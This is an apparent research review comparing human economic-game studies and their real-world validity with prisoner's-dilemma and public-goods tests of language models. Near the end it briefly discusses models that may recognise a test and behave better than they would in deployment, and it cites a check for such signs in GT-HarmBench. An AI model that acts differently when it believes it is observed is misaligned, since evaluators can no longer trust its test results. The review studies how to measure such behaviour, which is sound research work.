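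So an intervention that raises a game score can also change behaviour in another brief, anonymous choice a few minutes later. The other person had no chance to respond to any of those second choices. However, Capraro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the effect of a similar moral message persisted in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It is less clear what such a message adds where self-interest already keeps most people cooperating, or whether its effect would last through a month of dealing with somebody who takes advantage.

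Playing repeated games can also affect how people later behave in one-shot games. Dreber and colleagues cite an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand in which some people played repeated games that produced first-round cooperation of roughly 85%, and others played repeated games that produced roughly 15%. The two groups then behaved very differently in a dictator game. Dreber and colleagues found no such effect in their own data, perhaps because their treatments differed much less, with first-round cooperation of 54% in the least rewarding one and 75–79% in the others. A one-shot score may therefore reflect a person's recent experience as well as their general disposition.

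Differences between people persist from one game to the next, but they are modest compared with the effect of the rules. Givers and non-givers differed by about 16 points in the treatment where giving mattered most, and the moral question was associated with a 15-point difference in cooperation. Letting two strangers see and answer each other's choices within a second raised the median pair's mutual cooperation from zero to 89%. The measures differ, and a gap between people can't be compared exactly with the effect of a rule change. Still, how fast students can react to each other would be a better guide to how much a group will cooperate than how generous they are.

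## Human field studies from games to ordinary life

Economists have argued for almost two decades about whether people's behaviour in economic games shows how they act in ordinary life. The dispute took shape with Levitt and List's (2007) *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, which gave reasons to expect people to be more generous in a laboratory than outside it.

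### The dispute over laboratory generosity

In Levitt and List's model, people care about both how a choice affects their wealth and how moral it is. They are less willing to act selfishly when doing so would harm others more, when the norm against it is stronger, and when other people are watching more closely. Larger stakes usually make wealth matter more. A typical experiment combines close observation with small stakes, and the volunteers who take part may be unusually keen to help a researcher. A person whose preferences don't change could therefore share in the laboratory but not at work.

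Their main example comes from List's experiments with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, a buyer offered a price and the dealer chose the quality of the goods, knowing that better quality cost more. Dealers gave better quality to buyers who offered more, although they didn't have to. List then sent buyers to dealers' stands at a card show, where the dealers didn't know anyone was recording their behaviour. When buyers couldn't verify a card's quality and were unlikely to return, price and quality were only weakly correlated. Dealers supplied high quality only when buyers could check it and might come back.

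Levitt and List also cite evidence that small changes inside the laboratory affect how people play. In one experiment, 46% of people gave away at least $3 of $10 under normal conditions, but only 16% did so when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. Other researchers' data cast doubt on that result. In another experiment, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20%. Players of a prisoner's dilemma defected at very different rates depending on whether the experimenter called it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game.

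People also interpret games through their experience of ordinary life. Henrich and co-authors ran one-shot games in 15 small-scale societies and found that behaviour varied widely between them. The Orma, a people in Kenya, likened the public goods game to the *harambee*, a local collection for projects such as roads and schools, and gave generously.

Most real dealings repeat, so people may play a one-shot game partly as if they will meet the other player again. Levitt and List treat this as a flaw because an experimenter could mistake a habit of protecting one's reputation for altruism. But a score that includes habits from repeated dealings may predict sustained cooperation better than a pure measure of altruism would.

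The economist Colin Camerer replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2011) that an experiment needn't imitate any particular setting, because its purpose is to establish how incentives, rules and personal characteristics affect behaviour in general. Experimenters can also change most of the features that Levitt and List criticised, for example by raising the stakes, recruiting professionals or making choices anonymous. Camerer found no replicated case in which results failed to generalise when researchers had closely matched the laboratory to the field. He also reanalysed the sports-card data and considered the evidence of a difference weak. Al-Ubaydli and List responded in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that economists need more field experiments before drawing strong conclusions.

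Much of this dispute concerns the level of cooperation. To learn whether the most generous dealer in the laboratory is also the most generous at a card show, researchers have to observe the same people in both settings. Levitt and List wrote in 2007 that they knew of no evidence that people with strong social preferences in the laboratory behave similarly outside it, although Dean Karlan had published roughly such a result in 2005.

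### Following the same people out of the laboratory

Researchers have since run dozens of such comparisons. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which only 39.7% of the correlations between games and field behaviour were statistically significant, and the average correlation was 0.14. If both measures follow a bell curve, the person with the higher game score in a pair is also the more cooperative one outside the laboratory about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

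The average comes from 68 correlations, and fewer than half of the studies reported any. Results also varied widely between studies, and some found a useful relationship.

Karlan (2005) had members of a group-lending programme in Peru play a trust game and a public goods game, and then examined whether they repaid their loans. People who returned more money as trustees were less likely to default. Sending more money as a trustor did not predict good repayment and, if anything, was associated with more trouble repaying. Karlan suggested that sending partly measures a willingness to gamble. A single trust game score that combined the two roles would have hidden this difference. The meta-analysis counts 24 regressions in this study, ten of them significant.

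Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) studied fishers in Brazil who share the same waters. A net with small holes catches more today, but it also takes young fish before they can breed. Fishers who contributed more in a public goods game used equipment with larger holes, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the meta-analysis. More patient fishers also used larger holes, but patience didn't predict contributions in the game, which was designed without later consequences and so didn't measure that trait.

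Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) compared 49 groups in Ethiopia that each managed a shared forest. In a public goods game, group members said how much they would contribute for each amount the other player might contribute. The researchers used these answers to identify conditional cooperators. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests, as measured by the number of young trees. Conditional cooperators also spent more time patrolling for people who took too much wood.

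**Donations in Zurich.** Benz and Meier (2008) had records of whether university students gave to two social funds, a choice the students faced every semester. The researchers invited some of these students to a laboratory and gave them money that they could donate to the same kind of cause. All four correlations between laboratory giving and past or future giving were significant, with an average of 0.30, so the experiment ranked students somewhat better than chance. But it greatly overstated the generosity of students who had never given to the funds. According to Levitt and List, these students donated 60% of their money in the laboratory.

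Gurven and Winking (2008) found no such relationship among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia. They compared giving in several economic games with food sharing, visits, communal work, contributions to a feast and other behaviour. The meta-analysis lists four correlations from this study, none significant, averaging −0.15. Gurven and Winking concluded that the circumstances of each choice may matter more than stable differences in personality.

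### A systematic test in London

Most of these studies paired one or two games with one kind of field behaviour. That makes it hard to know how many other pairs would have shown no relationship, especially since journals are more likely to publish positive results. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tried to avoid this problem by testing many pairs and reporting them all.

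The study had 363 participants from the London School of Economics, mostly current and former students. On one day, they answered questions about good deeds in their past. On another, they played seven one-shot games for real money, including dictator, trust and public goods games. On a third day, they completed an unrelated task and received £30 in notes and coins. Outside the laboratory, a research assistant then asked each of them for help or a donation. The participants didn't know this was part of the study.

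| Request | People approached | Share who agreed or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two light boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them. Only one was significant, about what chance would produce. In the published version, according to LSE's *Learning about pro-social behaviours out of the lab*, one of 40 was significant, but not after correcting for the number of tests. The games predicted self-reported good deeds slightly better. Three of eight decisions correlated significantly with the overall self-report score, but none of the correlations exceeded 0.2.

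Each group was small. With 50 people, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only a little more than half the time, so a single null result is weak evidence. The 48 results are more informative together. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives about eight significant results if every true correlation was 0.14, as in the meta-analysis, and two or three if every one was zero. The tests overlap, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that the relationship in these brief encounters is even weaker than the published average.

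The scores weren't simply random, since most decisions in the games correlated significantly with one another, in line with the cooperative phenotype described earlier. But this consistency did not extend to behavior outside the laboratory. Validating one economic game against another therefore may not show that either predicts behavior in ordinary life.

### What separates the hits from the misses

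One difference between the studies is the outcome they measure. Agreeing to carry a box is a single event, which may depend on whether somebody is late for a train. A loan record combines many payments, and a fisher uses the same net day after day. Suppose that the true correlation between a game and a person's usual behaviour is 0.4, that the game's reliability is 0.5, and that a single good deed has a reliability of 0.2. The attenuation formula then gives an expected correlation of 0.13 between the game and a single deed. Averaging ten comparable deeds raises it to 0.24.

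Averaging can't explain everything, because Gurven and Winking recorded several kinds of everyday behaviour and still found no reliable relationship with behaviour in the games. Perhaps this is because giving money anonymously has little in common with sharing food among neighbours, so the resemblance between the game and the field setting may matter too.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether a dictator game predicts giving outside the lab better when it resembles the real situation. They started with an ordinary game between students and changed it in steps. The recipient became somebody in real need, the student had to earn the money first, and a face-to-face request replaced the anonymous choice. A few days later, participants walked through a university square and met a woman collecting for a charity. The game's correlation with their donations rose sharply as it came to resemble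 this encounter. A few weeks later, the same participants received an email with a link about volunteering, and the added features did not improve the prediction of who would follow it.

A game can thus become good at predicting behavior in one situation without becoming a better measure of kindness in general. But if the game works only when it closely copies the field setting, it is useful only for settings that researchers already understand well enough to copy.

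Researchers can also decide after seeing the results whether a game resembles a field setting. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that when no correlation appears, a researcher can say the game was never meant for that setting, and when one appears, the researcher can easily think of an analogy. To provide a fixed standard, they reviewed published papers and asked experimental economists which settings they expect each game to predict. Charity made up about 48% of the settings the economists suggested for the dictator game, and taxation and environmental policy together made up about 24% for the public goods game.

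By this standard, the fishers' nets and the forests were reasonable places to look for a link to the public goods game. The standard also makes the London experiment harder to dismiss. That experiment compared giving in the dictator game with responses to real requests from charities, where economists most expect a link, and found no significant correlation. Its one significant result linked a children's charity with sending money in the trust game. Charity made up only 2% of the settings that economists suggested for that game, which strengthens the case that the result was due to chance.

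Voors and co-authors (2012) compared farmers' choices in a public goods game in Sierra Leone with the same farmers' behaviour in a real development project. They found no meaningful correlation, although both the game and the project involved a shared benefit. A game that seems to suit the setting can still fail to predict behaviour there.

The prediction in Ethiopia may have succeeded partly because the study measured conditional cooperation. Protecting a forest requires people to keep contributing if others do, and to respond if others stop, so a measure of how people react to one another should predict this better than the size of a single gift. The study also differs from most others in predicting the condition of a group's forest rather than an individual's behaviour. Averaging over a group removes some of the chance variation between its members. Because the study differs in both ways,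 it can't show which difference made the prediction work.

Group results also leave the direction of causation uncertain. People who live beside a well-managed forest may learn that others keep their promises, and then cooperate conditionally in a game. The Orma's reaction to the public goods game makes this plausible. Game scores could still predict which forests will do well next year, but training people to score higher might not improve the forests.

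Careless answers are a more ordinary reason for weak correlations. In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) gave people two games in which cooperating earned a player more whatever the other did and also raised the pair's total, so almost no motive, selfish or generous, could justify defecting. From people's choices, they estimated that 14% of participants in a laboratory were ignoring the payoffs, compared with 19% on Prolific and 60% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, both online recruitment sites. Everyone in the analysis had passed a test of understanding. A researcher who used only a prisoner's dilemma would have counted some of these arbitrary choices as cooperation and others as selfishness.

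The field studies suggest that games predict behaviour better when they involve the same kind of decision as the field task, and when the field outcome adds up many acts. The evidence for measuring conditional cooperation and for using group outcomes is weaker, because the best example did both and their effects can't be separated. None of these features guarantees that a game will predict field behaviour. Even the more successful individual-level studies found correlations of about 0.3, which means that the person who scores higher in the game is the more cooperative of two people outside the laboratory about 60% of the time.

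### Interventions in the field

The moral question that Capraro and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma also raised average giving in their dictator game, from 21.2% to 30.6% of the money, a relative increase of 44%. They then tested similar questions on about 1,800 potential donors to a crowdfunding campaign for humanitarian organisations, and donations also rose by about 44%.

The match in size may be luck, but the effect went in the same direction in a laboratory-style game and in real donations. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the result doesn't show whether people who give more in the game also donate more. The crowdfunding donation was also a single gift to strangers, so it is much more like a dictator game than like months of joint work.

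Other interventions may have large effects in the field that would not appear in a one-shot game. Levitt and List describe a British fruit farm where managers paid workers according to how their output compared with that of others, so one person's hard work reduced everybody else's pay. Workers took this harm into account and held back only when they could see one another's output. Visibility changed their behaviour because colleagues could react to it. The workers cooperated with one another by picking less fruit, however, which their employer did not want.

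### People and copies of a model

The human studies compare many individuals with different upbringings, habits and histories of being helped or cheated. A game score has to detect those lasting differences. Copies of one language model share the same training, and if they also run under the same prompt, their answers vary mainly by chance. Running a model 363 times is therefore closer to testing one Londoner 363 times than to testing 363 Londoners. It can give a precise estimate of how that model plays, but it can't show whether models that play more cooperatively also work more cooperatively.

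For that question, the number of subjects is closer to the number of distinct models. Different prompts may add variety, but ten prompted versions of one model still share what it learned in training, so they aren't ten independent subjects. The human correlations can't simply be applied to models either, because models from different developers might differ much more than people do, or hardly at all, and that could change the correlation.

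The lessons about measurement carry over more easily. A researcher can test the same model in the game and at work, record many acts instead of one, and report every comparison. The control games that Gupta and colleagues used would also take little compute. In those games, cooperating is better for every player, so a model that refuses to cooperate has probably misunderstood the game, and its defections in a prisoner's dilemma are poor evidence of selfishness.

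The forest study is harder to apply to language model agents. Its predictor was the share of conditional cooperators in each group, which varied because the members were different people. In a team of identical copies under one prompt, either all or none of the agents will tend to be conditional cooperators. A developer who deploys such a team mainly needs to know how the model responds to copies of itself. The mix of dispositions matters more when the agents run on different models, or when instructions and memories have made the copies behave differently.

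## One-shot game tests of language models

A one-shot test takes minutes and costs little, so researchers can run it on every new model. But their choice of prompt can make the same model look generous or selfish.

### How a test is run

In each trial, the model reads the rules in a fresh conversation and names its choice. A prompt for the prisoner's dilemma might read:

> You and another participant each have 100 points. You can give your points to the other participant, who receives double, or keep them. The other participant has the same choice, and neither of you sees the other's decision before choosing. Do you give or keep?

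The payoffs are those that Tewolde and colleagues use, multiplied by 100. The prompt sets no goal, so the model has to assume one. If the researcher adds the sentence "Your goal is to finish with as many points as possible," keeping is the correct answer because it always earns more. A model that still gives has misunderstood the game or ignored an instruction. Without the added sentence, giving is evidence of how the model behaves when it has no assigned goal, but researchers call both results a cooperation rate.

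Tewolde and colleagues gave their models such a goal, and most nearly always defected. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) set no goal, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its points away in 95 of 100 trials. The two studies used different models, so the goal may not explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave its points away in only 3 of 100 trials without any goal. A deployed purchasing agent usually has a goal, such as low cost, and some rules of conduct, so neither prompt exactly matches its instructions.

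Researchers also differ on what counts as one-shot. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines one-shot cooperation as cooperation between agents who have never met, know nothing about each other and will not meet again. Li and Shirado tell the model that future interaction is uncertain, so it could cooperate to protect a relationship that might continue.

Models answer partly at random, so researchers repeat each trial. If a model cooperates in 95 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its cooperation rate runs from about 89% to 98%, which is precise enough for most comparisons. A program then searches each reply for the name of an option, and another language model may read the longer replies. When a reply names no option, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ask again up to twice and then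 record a defection. This rule would make a model that often refuses to answer look selfish, although they kept such cases to at most 2% of decisions.

### Early generosity and the effect of reasoning

Many early experiments used repeated games. Fontana and co-authors had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at random, at varying rates. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), all three models cooperated at least as much as a typical person, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 seldom retaliated against an opponent that defected only occasionally. Akata and co-authors tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models on a wider set of two-player games. The models did well in games where self-interest was enough and worse in games where the players had to coordinate.

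GPT-4o was similarly generous in one-shot play, cooperating 95% of the time. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a human average of about 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

Some models also respond less than people do to the prospect of meeting the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when the researchers shuffled partners. A Qwen model cooperated in every round either way. When partners were shuffled, a Gemma model's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and a Phi model's rose from 28% to 50%. Qwen's rate with changing partners perfectly predicts its rate with a fixed partner, but only because shuffling, which roughly halved cooperation among people, had no effect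 on Qwen.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through many intermediate steps before answering, often behave differently. Li and Shirado compared models with and without this ability, using 100 trials of each game:

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
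| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Most of these pairs may differ in more than reasoning, because the developers trained the two models separately. In the Claude pair, however, the researchers only switched a setting, and the effect is small. They also made GPT-4o reason in fifteen steps in the public goods game, and its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. The effect of reasoning on cooperation can therefore vary widely between models.

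Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, and each copy received 20 new tokens per round. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without those options. The prompt stated no goal. Four models without special reasoning training contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in the experiment that inspired the design. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. However, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini figures each come from a single run.

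Higher contributions did not always leave the group better off. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more than at either lower setting but earned less per round. GPT-4o contributed slightly less than GPT-4o-mini but earned 48.1 tokens per round, compared with 41.4 for GPT-4o-mini.

Two models appear in both studies, which allows a rough check on the one-shot scores. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of one-shot public goods trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 23%. Over 15 rounds, they contributed nearly the same amount, 13.7 tokens for GPT-4o and 14.3 for DeepSeek-V3. The longer game also had rewards, punishments and a different prompt, so repetition alone may not explain the change. Still, a developer who chose GPT-4o over DeepSeek-V3 because of the one-shot scores would not have gotten higher contributions in the longer game.

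One-shot scores predicted the level of cooperation when Li and Shirado put four copies of one model together for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate, and groups of o1 stayed near 20%. In mixed groups, GPT-4o cooperated less over time and o1 cooperated more, so the difference between them shrank. With two of each, the overall rate ended below 50%.

Affonso's 2026 results suggest that reasoning does not always make models more selfish. The study tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them repeated. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This variation was more closely related to a model's developer than to its reasoning ability, size or generation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated at nearly the same rate with its thinking mode on (26.5%) as with it off (28.5%).

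Scores also changed between versions in ways that would have been hard to predict. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini among OpenAI's smaller models, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. A developer who upgrades a model therefore can't assume the old score still applies.

Reasoning may also make models more responsive to their partners, which a one-shot test with an unknown partner can't show. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI responded more to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told nine models how similar their partner was to them, and all but GPT-4o switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity. If the partner will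 probably make the same choice, defecting mostly leads to mutual defection, so even a selfish player can have a reason to cooperate. A reasoning model that defects against a stranger might therefore cooperate with its own copies if it knows they are copies.

### Payoff size, language, persona and story

In standard game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number makes no difference to how players should behave. The multiplier cancels out of the threshold for cooperation in a repeated game, (T − R)/(T − P). Han and colleagues tested whether language models also behave the same way when payoffs are scaled. Each of five models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with instructions to minimise its own penalty. The penalty was 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and 10 for a lone cooperator. They multiplied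 these penalties by ten different values, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 10,000 games in all.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Every model's rate varied across scales by more than chance would explain. Grok had both the lowest and the highest rate of the five models, so it ranked last at one scale and first at another, although the incentives were identical. The largest changes occurred when the penalties were small fractions, so researchers could avoid much of the problem by using ordinary whole numbers.

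Each prompt also contained the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen cooperated more when told that it was selfish, by 91 percentage points at the two smallest scales and 68 points at the others. Grok also cooperated more when told that it was selfish, at every scale. Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told that they were cooperative at the larger scales, but less at the two smallest. One possible reason is that the prompt described a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect may be one who helps the police. That wouldn't explain why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini as the penalties grew.

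Personas worked more as expected in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026). Four small models, each given short biographies, played a 15-round game in Portuguese that resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most, but two of the models cooperated throughout most of their sessions.

The wording of a persona can matter as much as its content. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared plain, descriptive and tabular versions of the same strategic persona. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one. The largest difference between any two versions was 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game itself in terms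 of morality or risk had smaller effects, of 3 to 19 points. Deciding whether two persona descriptions are equivalent takes judgement, whereas the payoff scales are equivalent by construction.

Switching from plain to descriptive wording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played a copy of itself, but by an average of only 27 points against four scripted opponents. Claude and Gemini also changed more when playing copies of themselves, but DeepSeek changed less. A researcher who tests a prompt only against scripted partners could therefore badly underestimate its effect on a team of agents.

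In Han and colleagues' experiment, the language of the prompt changed both how much the models cooperated and how sensitive their cooperation was to payoff size. No single language produced the most cooperation in every model. Part of the language effect may come from translation, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but contained an instruction to maximise a reward.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, replaced abstract points with realistic stories. Starting from a catalogue of about 1,600 AI risks, they used GPT-5.1 to write and screen 1,535 scenarios based on six simple games, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas. In one scenario, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose faster deployment.

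Fifteen models each played these scenarios against themselves, once per scenario. In the prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When given only the payoffs, without the stories, models made the self-interested choice about 91% of the time on average, similar to the near-uniform defection in CoopEval. Testing models with only a payoff table can therefore miss large differences between them that appear when the same game has a story.

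Even adding numbers to a story reduced the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across prisoner's dilemmas and another game, Chicken. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

Deployed agents seldom see a payoff table, so the stories are closer to their work than a table is. But the stories involve autonomous weapons and rigged elections, and most of the agents' work doesn't. A model that cooperates because the stakes are catastrophic may behave differently when agents are competing for ordinary stock, such as a pallet of bicycle chains.

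### Averaging over many prompts

The tests can still be useful even if their scores are sensitive to wording. If each prompt distorts the scores in its own way, the distortions tend to cancel out when researchers average over many prompts. For example, if scores from a single prompt had a reliability of only 0.2, the average over 20 comparable prompts would have a reliability of 20 × 0.2/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 0.83.

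Such an average can be very stable. For GT-HarmBench, Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of their models five more times on 278 scenarios. The models repeated their majority choice in 92% of cases, and their overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. In the prisoner's dilemmas, scores varied so little between runs, compared with the differences between models, that the implied test-retest reliability is about 0.98.

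Repeat runs sometimes vary more than this. In one condition of *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout answered without explicit reasoning and had a long record of past rounds in its prompt. Its average cooperation rate was 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 46.9 percentage points across three runs. Two runs near 100% and one near zero would produce those figures.

Averaging also can't remove a distortion that every prompt shares, such as whether payoffs appear as numbers. To find out how much this matters, researchers can compare scores from tests with very different formats. Five models have scores both in GT-HarmBench and in the repeated games that Affonso ran:

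| Model | Cooperation in Affonso's abstract, repeated games | Both copies cooperate in GT-HarmBench's one-shot stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69–72% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

Claude ranks first in both, but the two Gemini models swap places with the two GPT-5 models. The rank correlation is only 0.2, though five models are too few for a reliable estimate, and the partners also differed.

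Strategic cooperation can explain part of the reversal. In the repeated games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round 9, but never in round 10, when its partner could no longer respond. Its low score in one-shot stories fits that pattern. The GPT-5 models' results are harder to explain this way, because these models cooperated often in the stories but almost never in the repeated games. The moral content of the stories may have influenced them more.

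Gemini 2.0 Flash shows a similar gap between prompts. It cooperated in 96 of 100 trials in Li and Shirado's study, but in Affonso's its cooperation rate was at most 18.5% in every round, including the first. Experience from earlier rounds therefore can't explain the difference, but knowing that more rounds would follow might.

Scores from different games within GT-HarmBench agree somewhat better. Across its 15 models, scores in the prisoner's dilemma have a correlation of about 0.5 with scores in both Chicken and the stag hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating if each trusts the other to do the same. With so few models, the true correlations could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. Averaging over stories can therefore produce a very stable ranking on one kind of test, but this doesn't show that another test would rank the models in the same order.

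### Simplicity, competence and recognition

One of four common objections to judging cooperativeness by simple games is that the results depend on context. A related concern is that textbook games appear often in training data, so models may repeat what they have read. The high rate of defection when models see only the payoffs fits this explanation, but a model that worked out the answer would also defect.

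Another objection is that the games are too simple. GT-HarmBench has detailed stories, but each ends in one choice between two clearly described actions, and the model doesn't have to carry out the action it chooses. More complex tasks would be more realistic, but a low score on them might reflect poor planning as much as choosing not to cooperate.

An intervention that helps in one simple game can backfire in another. Cobben and colleagues added text about five arrangements, such as binding contracts or a trusted mediator. The mediator increased the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the scenarios. In Chicken, where two players head for a collision and each hopes the other will swerve, the text about contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, and the text about exchanging messages raised it to 26%. Crashes increased because models that expected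 the other player to swerve often went straight. Success in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore be weak evidence that contracts or messages help agents at work.

Models might also cooperate because they are bad at strategy. An agent that misses the gain from defecting could look safe in a test and behave differently once its abilities improve. This was a serious concern with early models but is less of one for some recent models. Gemini 3 Pro switched to defection in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate, which suggests that it took retaliation into account. In GT-HarmBench, models also chose the best outcome in 96–100% of scenarios where the players' interests didn't conflict. Like the control games that Gupta and colleagues used with people, these scenarios suggest that most defections in the prisoner's dilemmas didn't come from a basic failure to understand the payoffs.

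Models still vary in how competently they play. Han and colleagues found that all five of their models based their choices more on their own previous move than on their partner's. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated, which one could not infer from its moderate cooperation rate. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in 57% of final rounds is also hard to interpret. As Affonso notes, it may value cooperation for its own sake or may not apply the reasoning that leads to defection.

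The remaining objection is that models may recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Cobben and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check the reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised the test and changed their behaviour to pass it. It found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average, and in no more than 2% for any model. This suggests that models rarely try openly to pass the test, but a model could recognise the test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Li and Shirado's prompt, by contrast, begins by telling the model that it is taking part in a study. Scores from their experiments could still predict behaviour in deployment, but only if models act similarly when they don't believe that anyone is studying them.

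### Testing the parts of cooperation

Researchers could instead measure the separate properties that affect how an agent cooperates. These include:

- concern for others at a cost to itself, and patience
- the ability to predict how others will respond and to judge whom to trust
- honesty, and keeping promises when breaking them would pay
- understanding and following norms, and helping to enforce them
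- pursuing goals consistently and resisting exploitation

In this approach, researchers test how strongly an agent has a property and separately study how that property affects groups of agents. For the bicycle maker's agent, they might first test whether it keeps promises after receiving a better offer, using tasks as different as supply contracts, travel bookings and shared code. They could then vary promise-keeping in a simulated market and measure whether buyers and suppliers do better. They would use a full simulation to check a prediction, for instance that a market of agents with high promise-keeping scores will have fewer broken contracts.

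It is easier to write many different tasks for one property than for cooperation as a whole. Some of these tasks can look like ordinary work, which makes them harder for an agent to recognise as tests. The results would also be more useful to a developer, because an agent that defects out of impatience needs a different remedy from one that can't tell a dishonest supplier from a delayed one.

But the approach needs more evidence than a single cooperation score. Researchers might omit an important property or define one badly, and properties can interact. For example, promise-keeping helps a supplier's partners but may also make a price-fixing agreement last longer. Tests of promise-keeping could also be as sensitive to wording as the prisoner's dilemma, so researchers would still have to check them across prompts and against behaviour in longer tasks.

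## Experiments that add repetition, memory, partners and communication

A model's one-shot score doesn't show how it would act with a regular supplier, a long record of past deals or an enforceable contract. Researchers can test this by adding such features to a game one at a time while keeping its payoffs the same. In these experiments, the same models range from almost complete defection to almost complete cooperation.

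### Four additions to the same games

Tewolde and colleagues tested four additions in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Two sellers who both name 5 earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by naming 4. Sellers have the same incentive to undercut each other at 4 and at 3, until both name 2 and earn 2 each.

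The four additions were:

- **Repetition.** Agents keep the same partner, see the last three rounds, and know that each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another.
- **Reputation.** Agents get a new partner every round and see what that partner did in its last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Agents can let a mediator choose for them, knowing its rules in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone.
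- **Contracts.** Agents can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. If a defector must pay its partner 2 points, defecting on a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, which is less than the 2 points from cooperating.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves, voted on them, and then decided whether to use the winner.

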